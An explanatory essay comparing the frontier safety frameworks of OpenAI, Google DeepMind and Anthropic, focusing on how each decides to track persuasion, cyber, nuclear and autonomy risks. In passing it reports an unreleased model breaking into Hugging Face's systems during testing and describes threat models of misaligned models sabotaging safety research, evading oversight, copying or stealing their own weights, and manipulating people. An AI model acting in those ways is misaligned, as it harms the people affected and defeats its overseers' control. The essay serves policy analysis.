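# Why frontier AI developers disagree on tracking persuasion, cyber, nuclear and autonomy risks

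## What it means for a risk to be on a developer's list

A safety framework is a document that states which severe dangers an AI company will look for in its own models and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. All three are voluntary, and each company wrote its own and can rewrite it. Laws in California and the European Union now call for similar documents, but the companies can meet those duties in separate compliance documents, whose lists of risks may differ.

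The frameworks cover only the most severe harms, and the companies set the threshold differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic risk", which it explains with examples such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no figure for "severe". A single fraud or faked video falls below all of these thresholds, however much it harms the people involved, so a company can take a risk seriously and still leave it off its list.

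### From threat model to release decision

Listing a risk is the first in a series of linked steps. The whole series is easiest to see for biological weapons, because OpenAI gives a worked example.

Listing a risk starts with a threat model, which describes how something a model can do could lead to a specific harm, including who acts and how. In OpenAI's biological threat model, the actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The model helps this person make a known biological or chemical weapon, which makes terrorist attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent.

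A capability threshold expresses that path as a level of ability. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it gives the novice meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This comparison makes High a matter of uplift, the extra ability a person gains over the tools they would otherwise have, so a model that only repeats what a textbook and a search engine already gave that person has not crossed the threshold. A model reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full cycle of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. Across all its categories, OpenAI reserves High for capabilities that significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, and Critical for those that open a route with no ready precedent.

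The developer then evaluates the model. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and check whether the model can work with tools, for instance to order materials online. A real attacker would try to get round the model's refusals, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings. Automated tests run first. Staff set a score for each test beforehand, and a model that reaches it may be close to the threshold. Slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

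The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the next step is a report that lists each way the harm could still occur, the safeguard against it, and the evidence that the safeguard works. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

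Google follows much the same order. It sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly lower, so that a model does not pass the real one unnoticed between rounds of testing. A model that reaches the real threshold needs a safety case, a written argument, open to checking, that safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. The acceptable level depends partly on what other developers have released. If a rival's public model is as capable and less well guarded, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI has a similar exception with more conditions. It may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays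 more protective than the competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its current policy separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now uses a Risk Report, published every three to six months, to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

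Outside opinion on this change is mixed. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a British institute for AI governance, preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The change also means that an entry on Anthropic's list carries a weaker promise about release than one on OpenAI's.

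### What each status commits a developer to

OpenAI gives its strongest status, Tracked Category, to capabilities that meet five criteria. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures all three for every "covered" deployment. Covered deployments include every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier (even if it is only for internal use), and major changes to existing models, such as releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI also publishes the results for major releases.

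When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. For cybersecurity, it must also protect against the model itself misbehaving before using it at large scale internally. For self-improvement, High requires only tighter security. At the Critical threshold, the requirements begin during development, and in all three categories OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

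A Research Category carries much lighter commitments than a tracked one. OpenAI uses it for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking. The company commits to developing threat models, improving the science of measurement, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It does not have to set a threshold for these capabilities or test for them before each release. Some Research Categories can still lead to requirements tied to the tracked categories. For example, under "Long-range Autonomy" (acting through a long series of steps without human direction), OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High in cybersecurity. Misalignment is the danger of a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

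Google DeepMind's main status is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google assesses a new frontier model against its CCLs before the first outside release, and reassesses later versions if their added capabilities could change the earlier judgment. In the misuse domains, Google can release a model at a CCL to outside users only after an internal governance body has accepted the safety case. This condition does not apply to internal use. Google also recommends a level of security against model theft for each CCL, but it may instead judge that its existing security is adequate or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

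In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with OpenAI's Tracked Category. A model at a TCL still needs an assessment of the remaining risk and the governance body's approval for outside release, but it doesn't need a safety case, and Google recommends no particular security level. There are only two TCLs, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together and one for "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to understand the setting it runs in and get around basic oversight.

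Google marks one of its CCLs, the one for harmful manipulation, as exploratory. It uses the label to warn that the research is young and that it may substantially change both the threshold and its view of the risk. Google still applies the same process for assessing and approving a release as it does for cyber attack, and recommends the same security level.

On Anthropic's side the unit is a row in a table. Each row pairs a threshold with the company's own plan and with its recommendation for the industry. Anthropic has four rows:

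- help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- help for well-resourced teams in making new ones;
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where they could carry out sabotage;
- AI that automates, or dramatically speeds up, research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

For each threat with a row in its table, Anthropic must use every Risk Report to analyse the threat, estimate the risk left after its safeguards, and discuss whether its models have crossed the threshold. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis without waiting for the next report. Some rows also include concrete plans. In the first, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections or better ones, including automated filters on dangerous requests and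 controls on who may bypass them. It firmly commits to delaying a model only if the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and either Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

### The versions so far

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and the three documents have changed often since. The dates below are publication dates, except for Anthropic's, which are the dates its policy versions took effect.

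- **September 2023:** Anthropic 1.0 (19 September).
- **December 2023:** OpenAI's first framework, labelled Beta (18 December).
- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind 1.0 (17 May).
- **October 2024:** Anthropic 2.0 (15 October).
- **February 2025:** Google DeepMind 2.0 (4 February).
- **March to May 2025:** Anthropic 2.1 (31 March), OpenAI version 2 (15 April), Anthropic 2.2 (14 May).
- **September 2025:** Google DeepMind 3.0 (22 September).
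- **February 2026:** Anthropic 3.0, a complete rewrite (24 February).
- **April to July 2026:** Anthropic 3.1 (2 April), Google DeepMind 3.1 (17 April), Anthropic 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May) and 3.4 (8 July).

OpenAI's entry in that list is the oldest of the current versions, and the company has said that it needs replacing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules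 after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is doing so because the framework no longer fits the systems it is building, and that the company had paused some training and put its largest run on hold.

Two weeks later the company confirmed the finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, names Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it still links to the framework of April 2025. No finished rewrite seems to have come out by early December, so version 2 is apparently still in force. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that threshold first. The rewritten framework may change the Tracked and Research Categories, so the OpenAI column in the table below could soon be out of date.

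### Where the four risks stand

The table shows the current status of four risks under OpenAI's version 2, Google DeepMind's 3.1 and Anthropic's 3.4. It leaves out compliance documents.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Absent since April 2025 | Exploratory CCL for harmful manipulation; no TCL | No row |
| Cyber offence | Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds | CCL; no TCL | No row |
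| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Part of the combined CBRN CCL and TCL | No row; the weapons rows cover only chemical and biological |
| Autonomous replication | Research Category | No level of its own; nearest is the stealth and situational awareness TCL | No row of its own; nearest is the row on misaligned systems |

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, whether by legitimate means or not. Google lists a narrower risk, the misuse of a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. A model could be very persuasive without reaching that threshold.

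Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. It is hard to classify for a different reason. Google and Anthropic both have entries about models that escape human control, and a model that copied itself onto outside computers might well trigger them. But the thresholds in those entries concern evading oversight and carrying out sabotage, neither of which requires a model to copy itself. Google mentions in passing that its security measures also protect against a model stealing its own weights.

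Anthropic probably tracks more risks than its column shows. Its four rows are the minimum that a Risk Report must cover, and Anthropic can add other threats. It also lists weapons development among the fields in its row on automated research, though for now it evaluates only AI research there.

A developer can have safeguards against a risk that its framework leaves out, and persuasion at OpenAI is the clearest case. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it pointed to its bans on using its products to manipulate political views or for political campaigning or lobbying, and to its investigations of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. Nuclear risk is in the framework's Research Category. Regardless of what that category adds, OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and checks those refusals as part of its ordinary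 safety process. Anthropic handles harms outside its scaling policy through its Usage Policy, which customers must follow, and its research on societal impacts. Google likewise describes its framework as one part of a larger set of safety practices.

Unlike a threshold, these protections don't depend on how capable the model is. A usage rule applies to what customers do with a model, and monitoring mostly catches violations after release. A threshold in OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework applies to the model before outside release and gives the company a stated point at which to hold the model back or add protection. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but under version 2 it has not promised to delay a release at any level of persuasiveness.

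## The tests each developer says a risk must pass

The three companies use different methods to decide which risks to list. OpenAI checks each risk against five conditions. Google DeepMind works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the abilities the model would need. Anthropic compares threats and concentrates on the few it thinks matter most. Two companies can therefore agree on all the facts about a capability and still classify it differently.

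### Five conditions that must all hold

OpenAI begins with a broad review of what frontier models might do, using its own research and advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. It also takes legal and policy requirements into account. When the review turns up a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI decides whether to monitor the capability behind it. The capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

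- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model reaches OpenAI's bar for severe harm, thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome using existing tools, for which OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example.
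- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or they have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI acknowledges that another company's safety framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, partly informed this list.

A risk must pass all five tests, so even an enormous danger is excluded if nobody can measure the capability that causes it. But a whole area of capability qualifies if just one of its risks passes all five. OpenAI can therefore leave an area out only if it concludes that every risk it knows of there fails at least one test.

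Two of OpenAI's criteria are easier to meet than their names suggest. A "plausible" risk needs a causal path, but OpenAI sets no minimum probability that anyone will follow it. An old harm can count as "net new", because OpenAI considers whether the same kind of actor could already cause it at the same scale and for the same cost. For example, a type of attack that only governments could carry out in 2021 is net new if a model lets an amateur do it.

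Comparing models with a fixed year, 2021, lets OpenAI count gains that accumulate from one model to the next. If it compared each model with the previous year's tools, a series of small gains could add up to a large danger without any single model looking new. OpenAI uses a later baseline for AI self-improvement, where its High threshold compares a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers with how they worked in 2024.

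The requirements that a risk be measurable and that its harm be instantaneous or irremediable are harder to meet. A harm that builds up over years and that governments could repair fails the second requirement, however large the total harm. OpenAI does not say how quickly people must feel a harm for it to count as immediate, or how expensive a remedy can be and still count as feasible, so applying the checklist still takes a good deal of judgement.

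OpenAI's short explanation for tracking self-improvement suggests that it doesn't think its criteria need much argument, even for one of the three risks in its strongest category. The company calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, because AI capabilities could accelerate quickly, in ways that are hard to follow and with consequences that are hard to predict. It adds that it measures self-improvement with different tests from those for other kinds of autonomy. The explanation includes no estimate of likelihood or damage.

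A capability that doesn't meet all of OpenAI's criteria for tracking can still become a Research Category. OpenAI uses this status when it needs better threat models before it can measure a capability rigorously, or when a capability isn't dangerous by itself but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. It doesn't say which unmet criteria make a risk a Research Category and which remove it from the framework altogether. A risk that fails because it can't yet be measured could qualify later if researchers develop a good test, but better tests wouldn't help a risk that fails because its harm is slow and repairable.

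I expect critics of any such checklist to object to the measurement criterion first, since a danger can go without close monitoring simply because the science is young.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. This suggests that the company wants working tests before it makes commitments. An argument for this approach is that a commitment to act at a threshold means little if nobody can detect when a model has reached it.

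### From a path to a threshold

Google also starts with a wide range of possible risks, drawn from its own expertise, internal risk lists and outside research. It then names the domains where it believes future models are most likely to create significant or severe risks. Early research is enough to name a domain, and Google does not require a reliable test, a comparison with older tools or a harm that happens quickly.

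Within each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets its CCLs at the minimum abilities a model would need for them. If a path has five steps and an attacker can already manage three without help, the threshold would describe roughly what a model must be able to do to supply the other two.

Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This reasoning depends on how completely Google has identified the paths to such harm, because a model could cause it by an unforeseen route without reaching any threshold.

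Anthropic has run into the same difficulty. Its August 2026 Risk Report sets out eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and argues that the risk from any others is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of pathways. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company's answers to eight dangers it has already thought about reveal little about how it would cope with an unexpected one. That seems a fair objection to Google's method too, although OpenAI's checklist doesn't protect against unforeseen dangers either.

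Some of the considerations that OpenAI uses to choose its categories come up later in Google's process, when Google decides whether the remaining risk from a misuse capability is acceptable. Google can then weigh rivals' public models, how often related events have happened, and how bad they were. A release might therefore be easier to approve if people can easily cause the harm without Gemini, but Google doesn't give that as a reason to leave the domain off its list.

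Google's approach makes it easy to act early on a poorly understood risk, but it also makes Google's list hard for outsiders to check. Someone who thinks OpenAI has wrongly excluded a capability can argue about each of its five criteria. Google instead offers its judgement about where risks are most likely to arise, and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

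### Ranking threats against each other

Anthropic's scaling policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. The policy requires Anthropic to state in every Risk Report the criteria it used to decide which threat models to assess, but it has no checklist for choosing the risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. It refers to expected damages, which are the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of ten million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10 chance of 5,000 deaths comes to 500. Both outcomes are above OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but on this measure the first deserves twenty times the priority. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally.

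Anthropic also requires that AI have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or have done less damage in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and gives more weight to threats that arrive with little warning, since there may be no time to respond once they appear.

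Anthropic includes sabotage by its own models partly because sabotage of safety research, though it might hurt nobody directly, could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raised the probability of such a catastrophe by half, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself, which is enough to put it near the top risks. The company also wants early experience with problems it expects to meet again in other threats, a kind of benefit that OpenAI's checklist does not include.

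Anthropic does not require a threat to be measurable. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies the threat as automated research, which Anthropic kept on its list and still rated as a low risk. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's criteria, the loss of good tests would count against tracking a capability. Losing them is less of a problem for Anthropic, partly because its rows contain weaker promises about release.

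The February report defends a short list by arguing that concentrating on a few threats produces better safeguards and analysis, often with lessons that apply to other risks. Mowshowitz worries that the chosen threats will crowd out the rest. The August report provides some evidence for this, since it gave offensive cyber capability no chapter or risk rating of its own, even though that capability was, according to ai.rud.is, the largest single cause of changes in the document.

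Accounts of the August report differ on whether it covers three threat models or four, apparently because some count chemical and biological weapons as one threat while others count known and new weapons separately. The accounts describe the threats Anthropic chose but don't explain how it chose them, so they don't show whether its criteria have changed since February.

Under a ranking, unlike a checklist, a threat can drop out of the top group without becoming less dangerous, because others have become worse. Anthropic publishes neither a full ranking nor a cut-off, so it is hard to tell when this has happened. GovAI found that version 3.0 of the policy removed risks without explanation.

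### How bad is bad enough

The companies define severity differently, so their lists of risks could differ even if they agreed on everything else. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic's threshold looks higher still, since it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and includes existential threats among its examples. An accident that killed 5,000 people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition but probably not as a catastrophe under Anthropic's.

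Anthropic is more specific about new chemical and biological weapons. Its February report describes damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the July version of its policy covers events comparable to the pandemic or worse. For known weapons, Anthropic refers only to a serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google gives no figure, so it is difficult to tell whether its threshold is higher or lower than the others. California and the EU have their own legal definitions.

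### One invented capability under three rules

A hypothetical model can plan cloud-seeding flights so well that a small group could use it to divert rain from a large farming region. The drought would cost $400 billion over five years. No small group could have done this in 2021, and nobody has yet caused serious damage this way. Researchers have no reliable test of the model's skill because the results take several seasons to appear. Governments could ground the aircraft after the first bad harvest and restore the farmland. The chance of a successful attack is 1 in 1,000 each year.

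OpenAI would find this risk plausible, severe and net new. But the risk isn't measurable, and its harm is both slow and reparable, so the capability could not become a Tracked Category, though it might become a Research Category. Google could list weather as a domain based on early research if it judged that severe risks were especially likely to arise there, and it could label the threshold exploratory. Anthropic would probably leave it out because the expected damage is $400 million a year, there is little historical cause for alarm, and governments would have plenty of warning from a failed harvest. A rival threat with the same probability and $40 trillion of damage would have a hundred times the expected damage.

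Changing one or two of the facts moves the capability on some lists and leaves it where it was on others.

| Facts | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Not tracked; possibly a Research Category | Possible domain with an exploratory CCL | Probably no row |
| Researchers develop a reliable test | Still not tracked | Easier to set and apply a CCL | Little change |
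| There is a reliable test, and the farmland can never recover | Tracked Category | Stronger case for a CCL | Higher priority, but perhaps still no row |
| As first described, but an attack is 100 times more likely | No change | Stronger case for a CCL | Much higher priority; possibly a row |

In the last case, the expected damage rises to $40 billion a year, equal to that of the rival threat. OpenAI's answer stays the same because the risk had already passed the plausibility test, and a higher probability doesn't make it measurable or irreparable.

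How broadly OpenAI defines a capability could matter as much as any of these facts. If it placed rain diversion in a broader category, such as large-scale environmental engineering, and another risk in that category passed all five tests, OpenAI would track the whole category. Rain diversion would still fail the tests on its own.

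## Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic considered much the same capability, persuasion, and classified it differently, although their reasons were more alike than their decisions. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time had no threshold for persuasion or manipulation and explained why in a footnote.

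### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI (2023) worried mainly that models would make strong persuasion cheap. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore graded models by the best human persuasion they could match cheaply, whether in a fixed text or a live conversation.

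| Level | What the model can match | OpenAI's reason for the level | What followed if the risk stayed there after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect | OpenAI could release the model |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an average person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | OpenAI could release the model |
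| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections | No release, but development could continue |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No further development |

OpenAI didn't explain who counts as a country-wide change agent, though the leader of a national political movement is a reasonable guess. That leaves a very wide gap between Medium and High, and the upper end seems hard to test. Researchers can show one group an op-ed and another a model's article, but they can't run a trial on a country. OpenAI did warn that all its levels were speculative and would change with research.

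OpenAI had rated its models Medium for persuasion before it removed the category. A High rating, the next step up, would have blocked a release unless safeguards brought the rating back down. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, as saying it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems approached them. The timing looks awkward, but the gap between Medium and High was so wide that a Medium rating is a poor guide to how close a model was to High.

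In 2023 OpenAI called its four categories the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. One of them, persuasion, also included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into handing over information or access).

### The reasons OpenAI gave for removing it

OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph of version 2 and a line or two of the change log. The deciding reason comes in the paragraph's last sentence, where OpenAI notes that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and concludes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

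OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails or describe any threat model that it considered and rejected. Readers can't tell whether the company thinks persuasion could never cause harm on that scale or could do so only slowly.

OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples all concern provenance, meaning records of where content came from and whether AI made it. The company sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets a technical standard for such records, and has worked with lawmakers on provenance bills in Florida and California. OpenAI's old persuasion category covered both faked videos passed off as real and chatbots that gradually persuade people who know they are talking to AI. Provenance records help with the first problem but do much less about the second.

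The rest of the explanation lists the bans and investigations that continue outside the framework. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, bans political manipulation, and the company builds in safeguards to support the ban. OpenAI also studies the "persuasive and relational" capabilities of its models, including their effects on users' emotional well-being.

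OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, a status it created in the same document. Persuasion seems to fit the entry requirements quite well, since a risk can qualify even if its threat models are immature. OpenAI moved both nuclear risk and autonomous replication into this group. Of the four categories from 2023, persuasion is the only one that version 2 drops without a named successor.

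Parts of the persuasion category survive elsewhere in OpenAI's framework. Social engineering is now part of the definition of Long-range Autonomy, and deception is part of another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, which covers models that work against the controls placed on them. Both treat fooling people as a step towards something else, such as a cyber attack or an escape from oversight. The framework no longer covers a model that does its damage by changing what large numbers of people believe and do.

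### Google's threshold, phrase by phrase

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's new threshold five months later. It presented the threshold as a way to apply Google's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. It didn't claim that any Gemini model was close to the threshold.

Google defines the threshold in one long sentence, and nearly every phrase narrows the risk it covers. The April 2026 version repeats that sentence word for word. That version was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

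The model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". Google doesn't define either adverb. On a plain reading, "systematically" excludes a model that succeeds only with one unusually gullible user, and "substantially" excludes one that only nudges people very slightly. The second exclusion could matter, because slight nudges to enough voters can decide a close election. The wording also requires a change in behaviour, so a model that improved people's opinion of a doubtful investment would not qualify if nobody bought it.

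The change must happen in "identified high stakes contexts", which the framework doesn't list. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company concentrated on high-risk areas where its own experts judged severe harm to be "least remote". Google's later research covered areas including finance and health, and King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that a model's success in one area did not predict its success in another. That is a good reason to choose contexts in advance and test each one, but the threshold doesn't cover a context until Google has identified it.

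All this has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model", which King describes as direct interactions between people and AI. A propaganda article written by Gemini therefore seems to fall outside the threshold if its readers never exchange messages with the model, however many people read it.

The last part of the sentence requires that the change could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". According to a footnote, "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. As with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, gains from earlier models count, so a new model can reach the threshold even if it is no more manipulative than the one before it. "Expected" means that the probability of the harm counts as well as its size.

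According to Google's Gemini 3 Pro report, the framework considers only the outcome harms of manipulation, such as lost money, injury, psychological damage or weaker democratic institutions. It excludes process harm, which is the damage to a person's autonomy when someone bypasses their reasoning, even if no further harm follows. Google takes this distinction from a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, so the threshold covers people who use a model to manipulate others, but not a model that starts manipulating its users unprompted.

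### A provisional threshold with real consequences

Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory, a word it also used in September 2025 for its approach to misalignment. The misalignment levels were only illustrative, and Google attached no rules to them about which risks it would accept. But the manipulation threshold already carried the same release requirements as Google's other misuse thresholds.

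Google initially recommended level 2 security against theft of a model at this threshold, on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. It recommended the same level for cyber attack and CBRN weapons, and levels 3 and 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. Google said it did not go higher on manipulation because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could plausibly defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons count against security measures that would hinder innovation.

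In April 2026 Google raised its recommendation for manipulation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Possible measures include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, and 24-hour incident response. Google made the same change for cyber attack and CBRN weapons, and it kept both of its reasons for not going higher on manipulation, so the change doesn't show that it had become more worried about manipulation.

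The same update introduced the lower tier for significant but not severe harm, but that tier has no level for manipulation. Manipulation seems a natural candidate for one, since much of what people worry about, such as a campaign that swings a regional election, might well be significant without being severe. Google says it may add such levels for more risks as its threat modelling develops.

### Anthropic's footnote

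Anthropic addressed persuasion in two sentences at the foot of a page in version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force from May 2025 until the rewrite of February 2026. It acknowledged "the potential risks of highly persuasive AI models" and said it was consulting experts, but concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

In the footnote, Anthropic links to its own work on measuring how persuasive its models are, so it had some tests, but it doesn't explain what was missing. It may have lacked a convincing account of how a high score would lead to a catastrophe, or not known where to set a threshold.

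In version 2.2, Anthropic kept a separate list of capabilities that could pose serious risks but for which it couldn't yet set a threshold or choose safeguards, and it promised to keep assessing them. Persuasion was at roughly this stage, but the only capability listed was cyber operations. Persuasion was on neither this list nor the main one, so its position at Anthropic was much the same as at OpenAI. Anthropic's explanation left more room for it to come back, because a company that considers a risk poorly understood can be expected to return to it once the research improves. OpenAI had concluded that persuasion didn't belong in its framework at all.

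Google agreed with Anthropic that the research was immature, but it responded by setting a threshold that it expected to revise, whereas Anthropic waited.

### Whether OpenAI and Google judged the same thing

OpenAI's old persuasion category and Google's manipulation threshold overlap only in part. OpenAI's scale measured persuasiveness of every kind. If a health charity's chatbot had used accurate facts to persuade large numbers of smokers to quit, its success would have counted as evidence of a high level on that scale, even though nobody was harmed. King calls this kind of influence rational persuasion. Google's threshold covers only harmful manipulation, which King defines as exploiting people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. OpenAI's category also included mass-produced articles, which Google's wording seems to leave out.

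The two overlap in the worst cases. Suppose a chatbot could convince millions of savers that their banks, though sound, were about to fail, and they all withdrew their money in the same week. The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a model would plausibly have reached High on OpenAI's scale, and it would be a strong candidate for Google's threshold if Google had identified banking as a high-stakes context.

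Google's threshold therefore mostly covers a small, dangerous part of the area OpenAI removed. OpenAI needs only one qualifying risk to track a whole area, so a broad definition should have made persuasion easier to keep. The difference in definitions can't explain the two decisions by itself.

A better explanation is that the companies used similar considerations at different steps. Google first put manipulation on its list, then counted slow harm and society's defences against it as reasons to avoid the most expensive security. OpenAI treated the need for a response from society as part of the case for leaving persuasion off its list, and its general criteria exclude harms that are both slow and reparable. The companies still differ in emphasis, since Google thinks society can defend itself, whereas OpenAI thinks society needs to act. But neither describes persuasion as a fast-moving danger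 like a pandemic, even though Google lists it.

### The critics, and OpenAI's best reply

Experts disagreed about the removal from the start. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy and governance at RAND Europe, did not quite condemn it. He told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or fold it into its usage rules. He added that it remained to be seen how that would work in politics, because the persuasive power of AI there was "still a contested issue".

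Others were harsher. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other policy institutes, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion can be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. Much of the harm she describes would fall below OpenAI's severity threshold, so her objection is partly to the threshold itself and would apply to Google and Anthropic too. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but the article gives no evidence for this.

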